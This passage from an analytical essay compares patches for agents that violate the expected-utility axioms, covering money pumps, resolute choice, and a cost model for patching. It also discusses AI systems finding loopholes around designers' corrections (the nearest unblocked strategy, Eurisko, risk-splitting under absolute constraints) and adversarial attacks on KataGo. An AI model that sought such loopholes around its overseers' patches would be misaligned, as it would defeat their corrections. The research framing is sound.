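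A designer may foresee offers that the agent will not, however, and could fill the gaps in advance. Thornley considers an agent without foresight that will face one of two pumps, each with probability 0.5. In one, choosing B would lead to A+, so the agent loses out if it chooses A. In the other, choosing A would lead to a better version of B, so it loses out if it chooses B. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of losing out is

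0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Giving the agent a firm preference for A or B changes p but does not remove the risk of losing out. If the probabilities of the two pumps are 0.6 and 0.4, making the agent always choose B reduces its chance of losing out to 0.4. To reduce that chance further, the designer must give the agent foresight, and then the Caprice Rule can protect it without filling the gaps in its preferences.

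### Gambles between incomparable outcomes

When a trade's outcome is uncertain, an agent has to rank gambles before it can tell whether one option is strictly worse than another. Philosophers disagree about how to rank gambles whose prizes are incomparable.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) describe someone with a preferential gap between being a lawyer and being a poet. In one gamble, the person becomes a lawyer if a coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. The other gamble reverses the careers, which leaves the chance of each unchanged, and adds $1 to the salary however the coin lands.

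Stochastic dominance is the principle that a gamble is better if it gives the same chances of getting outcomes you prefer, so it favours the gamble with the extra dollar. But if the coin lands heads, the person has no preference between the two results, being a lawyer and being a poet with an extra dollar. The person also has no preference if it lands tails. Under a rival principle, statewise maximality, someone who won't prefer the result of the gamble with the extra dollar however the coin lands need not prefer that gamble now.

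Which principle the agent follows determines whether a trader can still exploit it. The trader could offer the first gamble in exchange for the second and keep the extra dollar. An agent that accepts stochastic dominance will refuse, but one that follows statewise maximality may accept. DSM won't prevent this trade, because the agent doesn't rank the first gamble as worse than the second.

Francis and Gustafsson defend stochastic dominance, as Ralf Bader did in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). One argument against it is that you may adopt now whatever attitude you know you will have after seeing the coin. Francis and Gustafsson reply with two gambles. One gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and the other reverses these prizes. After the toss you will certainly prefer one gamble's result to the other's, but beforehand you should be indifferent between the gambles.

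Another argument is that only outcomes matter, so states in which neither gamble gives a preferable outcome should be ignored. One gamble would then be better than another if it gave a better outcome in some state and never gave a worse one. Francis and Gustafsson show that this rule produces a cycle of preferences in a case with three equally likely states and an agent that prefers A+ to A but can't compare either with B.

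| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

The agent prefers G₁ to G₂ because G₁ is better in state 1 and the agent can't compare them in the other two states. For the same reason, it prefers G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. This cycle exposes it to a different kind of money pump from the one it avoided. One of Thornley's critics reasoned similarly about the uncertain offer of A+, arguing that refusing to swap A for B must be a mistake because the swap might bring A+ and otherwise brings B, which is no worse than A. Thornley answered that this principle also leads to cycles.

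Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument asks whether an agent should care which side of a coin brings which prize. An apple is better than poison in every respect, so it shouldn't matter whether heads brings the apple and tails the poison, or the reverse. The same is true of an orange and poison. Now let three equally likely states bring, in order, an apple, an orange and poison, and swap two prizes at a time:

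1. apple, orange, poison
2. poison, orange, apple
3. orange, poison, apple
4. orange, apple, poison

Each step swaps the poison with one fruit and leaves the remaining state alone, so the agent should be indifferent to the swap. The whole series swaps the apple with the orange and puts the poison back where it started. So the agent shouldn't care which side of a coin brings the apple and which brings the orange, even if it can't compare the two fruits. By the same reasoning, the person choosing a career shouldn't care which side leads to the law career, and so should take the gamble with the extra dollar.

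The argument assumes transitivity and that an agent should ignore any state in which two gambles have the same result. Someone could reject either assumption, but rejecting the starting point looks harder, because that would mean caring whether heads or tails brings the poison.

An agent with the two subagents described earlier also respects stochastic dominance in such cases. An even chance of A or B is worth 5 to each subagent. Adding 1 to the money score of both jobs raises this to 5.6 for the first subagent and 5.4 for the second, so both prefer the improved gamble. Petersen represents preferences with a set of utility functions in much the same way, so DSM in that form also prevents this exploit.

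### Preferences read off behaviour

Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic ones. Bales, who treats preferences as dispositions to choose, still suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds. On that view, if the graduate always keeps B when the alternative is A−, she prefers B to A−, even if she says she can't compare them. Thornley's rule then seems to give her a new preference, not just break a tie.

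But behaviour can also reveal a gap in an agent's preferences, though it takes more than one choice to distinguish a gap from indifference. As Bradley notes, someone who takes a banana when an apple is available shows only that their preferences permitted the banana. Thornley gives the example of an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for a slightly better version of B. If the agent had complete preferences and followed them at each step, the first two swaps would show that it was indifferent between A and B, so it would have to accept the third. Thornley's rule permits all three choices.

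On a behavioural reading, therefore, whether an agent's preferences are complete depends on which choices we observe, and completeness isn't true by definition. After turning down A, the graduate will always keep B over A−. If B and A− were the first two jobs anyone offered her, she might take either. An observer could detect her gap from both situations together, but not from the first alone. This leaves open whether long use of the rule would make her behave as if she had no gaps, a process known as trammelling.

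### How general the patch is

DSM prevents every money pump that depends on preferential gaps, provided that the agent can foresee its possible offers and its preferences are Suzumura consistent. The same rule works however many gaps the agent has. The agent doesn't have to decide how any of the incomparable options compare, but it does have to remember which options it has turned down.

The rule does not repair cyclic preferences. In the £3 pump, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it has swapped A for C, Thornley's rule forbids it from swapping C for B, because B is worse than A. But the agent prefers B to C, so the rule makes it act against that preference. DSM also fails when all three goods are available, because each is worse than one of the others, so Strong Maximality excludes them all.

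Thornley observes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so those arguments, as they stand, don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Such an agent may still be exploitable. For example, someone who can't compare two careers may have cyclic preferences among three stamps, and a trader who deals only in stamps can exploit that cycle.

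## Repairs for cyclic preferences and for unusual attitudes to risk

Thornley's rule and DSM can leave an agent's strict preferences alone because an agent with a preferential gap has no preference between the options in question. In a cycle, every step is a strict preference, so to stop losing money the agent has to give up one of those preferences or act against it. Choosing the wrong one can create a new cycle.

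### Removing one cycle at a time

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to A, C to D, D to A, and B to D. Two of the four trios form cycles, one among A, B and C and one among A, B and D. A trader exploits the first cycle, and the agent responds with the patch from the £3 pump, reversing its preference for C over A. This breaks the first cycle but creates a new one, because the agent now prefers A to C, C to D, and D to A. The cycle among A, B and D also remains.

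If the agent instead reverses its preference for A over B, both original cycles disappear and no new one forms. Its preferences then follow the order B, C, D, A, from most to least preferred.

| Preference reversed | Cycles removed | Cycles created | Cycles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D over A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B over D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
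| C over D | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The agent can work out these results by counting how many options it ranks below each one. Write w(X) for the number of options to which it prefers X. Reversing a preference for X over Y lowers the number of cycles by

w(Y) − w(X) + 1.

Here w(A) = 1 and w(B) = 2, so reversing A over B removes 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 cycles. Since w(C) = 2, reversing C over A removes 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. These counts include comparisons with D, which was not part of the trader's pump, so an agent that looks only at the pump cannot tell which reversal reduces the number of cycles.

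The agent can still recover from a bad choice. After it reverses its preference for C over A, its two cycles are A, B, D and A, C, D, and both depend on its preference for D over A. Reversing that preference gives the order A, B, C, D. The agent has then made two changes where one would have been enough, and A is at the top, whereas the single change would have put it at the bottom. Its final preferences therefore depend on which patches it tried first. The agent could also break the new cycle, A, C, D, by restoring its preference for C over A, but this would bring back its original preferences, and it could repeat the same two steps indefinitely.

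The agent can avoid returning to an earlier set of preferences by making only reversals that lower the total number of cycles. If it has a strict preference between every two options, such a reversal is available whenever a cycle remains, because two options must then have the same w, and reversing the preference between them lowers the total by one.

### How many cycles, and how few reversals

With an odd number n of options, an agent can have up to (n³ − n)/24 three-way cycles, which is 14 for seven options and 42,925 for 101. The maximum occurs when the agent prefers each option to exactly half of the others. Because these counts are equal, the first reversal lowers the total by only one, whichever preference the agent reverses.

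An agent with a strict preference between every two options only has to check for three-way cycles, because any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If it prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers A to C, then A, C and D form one. But if the agent has preferential gaps between A and C and between B and D, no three of the options form a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* extends the pump with the upfront fee to cycles of any length, so an agent with such gaps has to check for longer cycles too.

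Finding the smallest set of reversals that removes every cycle is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of options grows. A computer can instantly check all 5,040 orders of seven options, but 20 options have about 2.4 billion billion orders. A quicker method is to sort the options by w and settle ties by direct preference. In the four-option example, this gives the best order, B, C, D, A, but it doesn't always find the best one.

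An agent that converts to a utility function also has to rank its options. If it wants the ranking that overrules the fewest of its present preferences, it has to solve the same problem as an agent that uses local patches. Either agent can save effort by accepting a ranking that overrules more of its preferences.

The smallest repair may not be the most sensible one. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar but can taste a difference of two. If two cups taste the same, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar, and otherwise the sweeter one. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. With seven cups, containing one to seven lumps, there are five such cycles. Three reversals remove them all: the drinker comes to prefer two lumps to one, four to three, and six to five. The resulting order, from best to worst,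 is six lumps, seven, four, five, two, three, one. Always preferring the sweeter cup would take six reversals, but it is a single change to the drinker's rule, and it would also prevent cycles if an eighth cup were added.

A drinker who cared only about taste would have a less obvious problem. They are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one. These preferences form no strict cycle until small charges break the ties. The drinker then prefers one free lump to two lumps for a penny, two lumps for a penny to three for twopence, and three for twopence to one free lump. An agent that looks for cycles only among free options will miss this one.

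### Keeping the cycle and sticking to a plan

Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in a 1990 book, lets the agent keep its cyclic preferences. In the pump with the upfront fee, a resolute agent plans not to pay the £1 and then to refuse the free swaps for B and C. It follows this plan and keeps A.

An agent with cyclic preferences needs a rule for choosing a plan, because A, B and C are each worse than one of the others. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes an option if the agent prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything that option beats. This rule excludes A less £1, because the agent prefers A both to A less £1 and to B, the only option that A less £1 beats. A, B and C all remain, and the agent can plan to end up with any of them.

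At the last offer, the agent has already refused to pay the fee, and the plan requires it to refuse a free swap of A for C even though it prefers C. Gustafsson argues that the original reason for the plan no longer applies by then, because keeping A no longer saves the agent any money. But if the agent were going to accept C, it would foresee this and take B at the second offer, which would have given it a reason to pay the fee at the first.

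Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice, some of which are meant to keep the agent from acting against a preference. The agent might change its preferences when it adopts the plan, or make itself unable to depart from the plan. Gustafsson replies that either step is an extra option at the start and may have a cost. If binding itself costs the agent £2, it will do better to pay the trader £1. This limits resolute choice more than it refutes it, since an agent facing a loss of more than £2 would still do better to bind itself.

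In another version, the agent values keeping to its plans, or not being exploited, as an end in itself. Gustafsson considers this irrational because what the agent could have had earlier is a sunk cost. In the mildest version, the agent keeps to a plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This can protect an agent with preferential gaps, but not one with cyclic preferences, because at the last offer that agent prefers C.

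An agent might try a weaker patch than resolute choice, which Gustafsson calls self-regulation. It avoids, where it can, any step that might lead to a result it would not have chosen from the full list at the start. This stops it paying the upfront fee. But a trader can get round the patch with a lottery:

1. The agent holds a ticket with an equal chance of A, B or C.
2. The trader offers to go away for £1.
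3. If the agent refuses, the trader waits for the draw and then offers to swap its prize for the one it prefers, at a charge of £2.

Suppose the agent will pay £2 for any of these swaps. If it refuses the first offer, it will go on to pay for a swap and still have an equal chance of A, B or C, but be £2 poorer, so it accepts the first offer and pays £1. Self-regulation can't prevent this because accepting and refusing the first offer both lead to something the agent would not have chosen at the start. It could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every offer, but only a resolute agent, or one whose preferences were no longer cyclic, would refuse them all.

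### Paying to gamble, then paying not to

An agent can have complete and transitive preferences and still lose money because of its attitude to risk. The best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. In its dollar version, there are four options:

| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
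| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer option 1 to option 2, and option 4 to option 3. No utility function fits both preferences, because preferring option 1 requires 0.11u($1m) to be greater than 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0), and preferring option 4 requires it to be smaller.

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes how the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned this into a choice in two stages. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the agent draws an orange ball, it gets nothing. If it draws a white one, it can take $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The agent announces at 8:55 what it will do if the ball is white, draws at 9:00, and chooses at 9:05. At 8:55, planning to take the sure million amounts to option 3 and planning to gamble amounts to option 4, so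 the agent plans to gamble. But if the ball is white, it must then choose between the gamble and a sure million, and it may well prefer the million.

A trader can charge for both changes of mind. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket that pays $1 million if the ball is white. At 8:55 it pays $100 to exchange this for a ticket that gives it a gamble if the ball is white. If the ball is white, the agent pays another $100 to change back, leaving it with the original $1 million less $200. If the ball is orange, the agent wins nothing, as it would have with the first ticket, and has lost $100.

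An agent that prefers the gamble even in a straight choice will not be exploited this way. But Lotito shows that it has the opposite problem if an orange ball pays $1 million. Because it prefers option 1 to option 2, it then plans to take the sure million, but it changes its mind when it draws a white ball.

Gustafsson constructs a pump that works whichever way the agent would decide in the direct choice. A coin toss gives the agent option 3 on heads and option 2 on tails. After the toss, the trader offers to replace option 3 with option 4, or option 2 with option 1, for $200, and the agent accepts. But before the toss, the agent's overall chances are the same with or without these swaps: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. The agent foresees paying $200 for no improvement, so it will pay the trader $100 in advance to go away.

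### Repairs from Hammond, Machina and McClennen

Lotito compares the possible repairs by what each gives up. Three conditions together rule out the Allais preferences:

- Reduction: only the overall chance of each prize matters, however many stages there are.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent later does what it planned to do, unless it learns something new.
- Consequentialism: the agent's choice at any point depends only on what can still happen.

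In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond defended independence with an argument from consequentialism and consistent planning. Under his repair, the agent gives up the Allais preferences, so if it prefers the sure million in a straight choice, it must also prefer option 3 to option 4. This removes every exploit that depends on a violation of independence. But if the agent already satisfies the other three axioms, adding independence makes it behave as if it maximizes expected utility, so Hammond's repair changes the agent as much as full conversion would.

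Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives up consequentialism instead. On this view, a risk the agent has run still counts in its later choices, even after the risk has passed. At 9:05, the agent therefore still compares option 3 with option 4, as it did at 8:55, and gambles as planned.

McClennen's resolute agent also gambles, because that was its plan. Lotito regards the two approaches as substantially equivalent, since they lead to the same choices. But McClennen's agent may have to act against what it now prefers, whereas Machina's agent has no contrary preference at 9:05, because its preferences depend on the orange balls it might have drawn.

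A sophisticated agent predicts at 8:55 that it will want the sure million at 9:05, and plans to take it. It therefore behaves like an expected utility maximizer in the two-stage problem, but still prefers option 4 to option 3 when there is only one stage. In Lotito's classification, it gives up reduction. For an agent that prefers the sure million in a straight choice, the results are:

| Agent | Plan at 8:55 | Choice at 9:05 | What it gives up |
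|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | Gamble | Sure million | Dynamic consistency |
| Hammond's | Sure million | Sure million | The Allais preferences |
| Machina's or McClennen's | Gamble | Gamble | Consequentialism |
| Sophisticated | Sure million | Sure million | Reduction |

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that resolute and sophisticated agents can both violate independence without being open to money pumps. Thornley replied that sophisticated agents are still exploitable, and the essay's author accepted the correction. Suppose a sophisticated agent already holds the ticket to gamble, and a trader says he will offer it the sure million instead if the ball is white. The agent knows it would accept, which would turn its option 4 into option 3. It will therefore pay $100 at 8:55 to stop the trader making the offer, although it could have kept the gamble for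 free by refusing the offer.

Thornley also repeated Gustafsson's objection that a resolute agent either acts against its preferences or changes them. The essay's author replied that an agent can have preferences about the whole course of events, and that these preferences never change. This reply is close to Machina's position and answers the objection, but it requires the agent to care at 9:05 about what an orange ball would have paid. Gustafsson thinks that what can no longer happen should make no difference to a choice.

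An agent that only wants to stop losing money can ignore that dispute, but it has to keep a record of the prizes it missed as well as those it can still win. At 9:05, Machina's agent takes the gamble if an orange ball pays nothing and the sure million if an orange ball pays $1 million, even though its two options are the same in both cases.

Resolute choice suits Allais preferences better than cyclic ones. An agent with Allais preferences can rank all its plans at the start and keep to the best one, but an agent with cyclic preferences has no best plan, because whichever it chooses, there is another it prefers.

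Some agents with the Allais pattern need no repair. Thornley points out that getting nothing may be worse for someone who has just passed up a sure million. If the agent minds the disappointment, "nothing" and "nothing, with disappointment" are different outcomes, and a utility function can give them different values. The essay's author objects that any violation of independence could be explained away in this way. That is a fair objection when testing the axiom. But for an agent deciding whether to repair itself, it matters whether the disappointment is real, because if it is, removing the Allais pattern would mean giving up something the agent cares about.

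### Risks that an agent will not take at any price

Continuity needs the least repair of the four axioms. Bales, like Gustafsson, finds no exploit that guarantees a loss, only the near-pump, which he calls quasi-exploitation. For example, the agent that accepts no risk of death for a second candy bar will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of death, and will pay the same to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1%, or one in a trillion.

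These payments can be very poor value. At a penny for each one-in-a-trillion risk, the agent spends £10 billion for every death it can expect to avoid. An agent that considered death as bad as losing £10 million would pay the penny only for risks above one in a billion. The agent may also end up paying more than a penny. Gustafsson argues that an agent with an infinitely strong preference should pay any finite sum for the smallest change in its chances, and he calls this fanatical.

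The obvious patch is to ignore very small risks. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes something similar for AI systems with absolute constraints, such as a ban on killing that no amount of good could outweigh. The system gives each action two scores, one for how far it is expected to respect the system's duties and one for its expected value. It rounds the duty score, picks the action with the best rounded score, and uses value only to break ties. Without the rounding, the system could never drive to a supermarket, because every journey carries some risk of killing someone.

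But the rounding makes the system violate independence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers holds a bullet. If the bullet is in chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If the bullet is anywhere else, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and not pulling it will do no harm. Suppose the system rounds a 1% risk of killing to zero. Ronnie should then pull the trigger, because he might save many lives. Yet if he knew that the bullet was in chamber 1, he would have a duty not to pull it, and if he knew that the bullet was elsewhere, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. He should therefore refrain if he knows where the bullet is, wherever it is, but pull the trigger if he doesn't know.

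It seems a trader could exploit this by charging Ronnie $1 for not telling him where the bullet is. Ronnie could keep the dollar, hear the answer and pull the trigger anyway, but that might mean knowingly killing Amber. Barrington argues that such cases are not losses by the agent's own standards, because an agent with absolute constraints does not judge its actions only by their results, and it had ruled out the free alternative.

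Barrington also argues that training need not push such a system towards maximizing expected value. Developers could base its rewards on the risks it takes, for example by penalizing it for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers. The system would then gain no reward by breaking a constraint to avoid a pump. Alternatively, they could train one component to seek reward and another to veto its dangerous proposals. The first would learn that it gets no reward for proposals the second will veto.

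By this argument, developers can remove one source of pressure to convert, provided that the rewards or the veto match the constraint they intended. Barrington accepts that the system will have a motive to look for loopholes, such as splitting a forbidden risk into small pieces. If the system treats each 1% risk of killing as zero, it could take 100 of them in a row, with a 63% chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the system takes more risks, which would require it to keep a running total.

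### Patches for each axiom

| Axiom violated | Exploit | Patch | Coverage | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Swapping A for B, then B for A less £1 | Thornley's rule or DSM | Every pump that depends on gaps, if the agent foresees the offers and has no cycles | Remembering which options it turned down |
| Transitivity | Paying for each swap round a cycle, or paying a fee at the start | Reversing a preference | Cycles that contain that preference; may create others | A strict preference for each reversal, and a search for the right one |
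| Transitivity | The same | Resolute choice | Any series of offers the agent has planned for | Refusing swaps it wants when they come |
| Independence | Paying to gamble, then paying for the sure million | Machina's or McClennen's approach | Pumps that rely on a change of mind partway through a plan | Remembering prizes it can no longer win; for McClennen's agent, also acting against its present preference |
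| Independence | The same | Sophisticated choice | Paying twice, but not paying a fee at the start | Settling for plans it likes less |
| Continuity | Paying a fixed sum to remove a tiny risk; no guaranteed loss known | Ignoring or rounding off small risks | Payments to remove tiny risks | A violation of independence, and a running total of risks taken |

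## The cost of exploits that earlier patches did not cover

An agent that relies on local patches suffers losses from each exploit before noticing it, and then has to repair it. This continues for as long as exploits remain open and traders keep finding them. Converting to a full utility function takes one large effort at the start, so the comparison depends on how many patches the agent is likely to need.

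### A model of the running cost

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose an agent has n open exploits. In each round, someone uses one of them, the agent loses L, and it then spends p on a patch. The patch closes g exploits on average and opens b new ones, so the number of open exploits falls by g − b. Closing them all takes n/(g − b) rounds and costs

n(L + p)/(g − b).

Let n = 20, L = 3 and p = 1, so that each round costs 4.

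| Exploits closed per patch (g) | Exploits opened per patch (b) | Rounds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 50 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.2 | about 5 | about 21 |
| 1 | 1 | no end | no limit |

If full conversion cost 150 and closed all 20 exploits at once, patching would be cheaper in the first and third rows and more expensive in the other two. If each patch closes one exploit, the two repairs would cost the same when b is about 0.47. The agent has some control over g and b through its choice of which preference in a cycle to reverse, since reversing one can close two cycles while reversing another closes one and opens one.

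A patch can also open more exploits than it closes. A comment on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, an essay about correcting AI systems, quotes the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules let damaged ships change places with fuel tenders behind the lines. Eurisko used warships as the tenders, so fresh ships could replace damaged ones. From 1982, the tournament's directors made the exchange slower. Lenat reported that the new rules introduced more loopholes than they removed. For example, a fleet could sink its own damaged ship to avoid becoming less agile.

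The formula overstates the cost of patching if traders never find some of the exploits. If they find only five of the 20 exploits, the agent pays for five rounds, at a total cost of 20. Even if its patches open as many exploits as they close, the agent's spending doesn't exceed 150 until the 38th round. If one trader turns up each year, patching stays cheaper for 37 years.

But a single catastrophic exploit can make the formula useless. Suppose one of the 20 exploits would cost the agent 10,000 instead of 3, and there is a 2% chance that someone uses it before the agent patches it. That adds about 200 to the expected cost, which is more than the price of conversion. An agent that loses everything to an exploit can't pay for a patch, so there is no next round. A spending limit of £10 per trader would cap the agent's loss to each trader, whichever exploit the trader uses, but it would also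 rule out larger purchases that the agent has good reason to make.

### How often anyone uses an exploit

In the model, someone exploits the agent in every round. Bales argues that exploitation may be rare. An exploit costs the agent nothing unless someone uses it, and to do that a trader must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the means to do so. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, for example, the trader needs access to that mineral.

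Bales argues that company boards prosper despite their cyclic preferences. He extends this point to democracies, and credits the argument to Phil Trammell. Democracies compete for economic and military power although their preferences change with their governments. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X.

However, the example of the boards may hide some of the harm. Alice, Bob and Carol's board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A chair who wants X can hold a vote between Y and Z first, then one between Y, the winner, and X. A chair who wants Z can start with X and Y. The company pays no fee, so its accounts show no loss, but the chair has decided the outcome by choosing the order of the votes.

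The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a point about individuals similar to Bales's. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they don't usually lose money again and again to the same blatant trick. An AI system that was equally good at avoiding such tricks would face little pressure to adopt a full utility function. Armstrong thinks the pressure would be greatest in a competitive environment, where others are more likely to exploit the weaknesses they find.

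An agent may also be able to avoid traders it distrusts. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) quotes David Lewis on Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Lewis wrote that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business with him. He still considered it irrational to be open to a Dutch book, because it means holding contradictory opinions about the same transaction. But an agent that only wants to limit its losses can refuse the bets without resolving the contradiction.

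The philosopher Frederic Schick suggested a similar defence for the academic with three possible contracts. The academic may notice the pattern after two swaps and refuse any more, which limits the loss to two payments without changing any preference. The defence doesn't help against the pump with the upfront fee, because the agent pays once and the dealings end before any pattern appears.

An agent can suffer losses even when no trader is exploiting it. Bales notes that ordinary events can lead an agent through a bad series of choices, as when Omohundro's driver keeps circling between three cities. Such losses justify repairing only the preferences that everyday events trigger. An agent that patches as it goes is likely to notice these losses, because the same events keep recurring.

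Gustafsson argued in 2013 that cyclic preferences are a problem even in a single choice, because someone who has to pick one of A, B and C will end up with something they like less than another option. Levy replies that preferences between pairs need not determine someone's preference when all three are available. He borrows the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, but cultured to choose Rome over the mountains. If he can do any of the three, he can happily go to Rome. Levy's reply suggests that a cycle may do an agent no harm until someone offers it the options two at a time.

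AI systems could fare worse than boards or people. Bales suggests that a more intelligent agent may have finer-grained preferences, which can conflict in more ways. In the model, n would then grow as the agent became more capable. He also notes that an adversary might gain access to an AI system's source code, which could make some forms of exploitation more likely.

### Adversaries that look for a way round

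An adversary who can choose among exploits will do more damage than traders who find them by chance. Suppose 19 of the agent's 20 exploits cost it 2 each and the other costs 22, so the average is still 3. If each patch closes one exploit and opens none, five chance encounters cost the agent 15 on average. An adversary who knows all 20 exploits will start with the largest and take 30 in five rounds. Bales acknowledges that adversaries strengthen the case for full immunity, because they could target any exploitable preference.

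A patch may also leave a close substitute for the exploit it blocks. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system whose designers add a penalty meant to exclude the action it ranks highest. The system may then choose the most similar action that does not trigger the penalty. For example, if designers forbid a system that is supposed to make people happy from giving them heroin, it might find another drug with much the same effect.

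Yudkowsky was writing about designers who patch an AI system to correct its behaviour. When an agent patches its own preferences, the trader searches for exploits the patch does not cover. Suppose the agent in the £3 pump adopts a rule never to buy back anything it has given up. After the first two swaps, the trader ties a ribbon round A and offers it as a new item. The agent prefers this to B, so it pays the third pound. If the agent extends the rule to anything that looks like A, the trader can sell it a voucher for A.

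The problem arises when there are too many possible strategies to check. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can inspect the other eight and be sure that none is a disguised centre. Similarly, an agent with a strict preference between every two of seven options can check all 35 trios for cycles. If it removes every cycle, a trader who deals only in those seven options has no cycle to exploit, but the ribbon trick works because it adds an eighth option.

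An agent could raise g by learning a general rule from its patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner tells it not to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one, then a red one. The owner could keep adding colours, or the robot could infer from the first few bans that it should not break any vases. An exploited agent might similarly infer from the ribbon and the voucher that it should judge each offer by what it will finally own. One commenter objected that the simplest rule that fits the examples may be the wrong one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that it should get the button pressed.

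People who defend machine-learning models have met the same difficulty. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of these models, describes how researchers trained models to resist attacks that alter an input in a single step, and how others then developed attacks that use several steps. A later defence countered those attacks, but attackers broke it too. The paper concludes that an attacker only needs to find one route that the defences don't cover.

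### Attacks on a Go program

The most detailed evidence about repeated patching comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a freely available program, plays Go at a superhuman level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Each adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult the copy's neural network to predict its moves.

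Their first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, then passed too. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead at future moves). Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version. But when the researchers repeated their training method, they produced a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search before each move.

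The ring attack also won 97.3% of games against unpatched KataGo, so the patch did not create this weakness. In terms of the model, b may have been zero, but n was larger than anyone had assumed. The patch may still have made KataGo harder to attack, since the second adversary took about 109 times as much computation to train as the first. Part of that increase came from training the second adversary against versions of KataGo that searched deeply.

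KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the ring adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 steps of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation as before, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version using 4,096 steps.

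Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three more thorough defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained for longer on ring positions. They also trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, it learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the new version. They built a third Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's original design.

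| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by an adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

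In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It then can't capture a stone in return, because that would break a rule against repeating an earlier position. The other attacks are all versions of the ring, differing in its size, its location or the stones inside it. Humans find the differences subtle and can defend against each version about equally well, but a defence that KataGo learned against one often failed against the next. This closely matches Yudkowsky's description of X′.

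In the nine-round experiment, the defenders usually beat every earlier adversary, so each round did close its target exploit. But the results don't show how many exploits remained. The program might have started with 1,000 exploits and gained no new ones, or it might have started with ten and gained about as many as were closed. Patching would eventually end in the first case but not in the second, and an agent partway through such a series could not tell which case it was in.

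Tseng and colleagues are more hopeful about patching than readers might expect from the table. They found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. Their defences also made attacks harder. The adversary from outside the series won 81% of games when the defended program used 512 steps of search, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

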